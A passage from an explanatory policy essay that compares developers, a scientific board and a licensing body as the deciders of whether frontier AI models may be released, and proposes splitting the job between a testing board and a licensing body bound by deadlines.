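| Expertise | Knows its own model best; may know little about biology or war | Can include biologists, security experts and critics; depends on the developer for access | Can use secret intelligence and its own testers; competes with companies for staff |
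| Independence | Profits from the decision | Good, if it controls its own money and membership | Free of the developer's profits, but open to politics and lobbying |
| Speed | Immediate | Weeks or months | About a month under the June order; possibly much longer with appeals |
| Reach across borders | Its own models, anywhere | Advice only, unless governments or companies agree to obey it | Companies within its jurisdiction |

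Developers know the most about their own models, but they also have the worst incentives when deciding what to release. Each developer decides only for its own models, so a careful company can't do much about a careless one. But when developers decide, no single official can keep a useful model from everybody.

A scientific board is the most attractive option in principle. It could publish its reasons, hear from critics and include people who don't work in AI. But without legal power it would depend on companies to submit their models, and the least careful company would be the least likely to do so. It might also be too slow. The new American review body for pathogen research normally has 90 days to make a recommendation, while Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after the closed model it matched. A board that took 90 days to review that closed model would have decided too late to affect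 who had the capability.

A licensing body could make companies comply, and Amodei's proposed mandatory tests would need something like one to enforce them. The usual objection is regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety end up protecting the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who raise this objection. Exempting weaker models would reduce the risk of capture. A different danger appeared in June, when officials who had a quarrel with the maker of Fable 5 withdrew it with no published standard to follow.

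It would probably be best to divide the job between two bodies. A board of scientists could test the few most capable models and publish its findings, leaving out dangerous details. A licensing body could block a release only on the basis of those findings and within a fixed time, and would have to defend the decision in court if the developer appealed. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This would be slower than leaving everything to the developer, but it would separate the people who assess the danger from anyone with something to gain or a grudge.

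No national system of this kind would stop a company abroad from publishing an equivalent model. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. These steps fall well short of an agreement on a common test.
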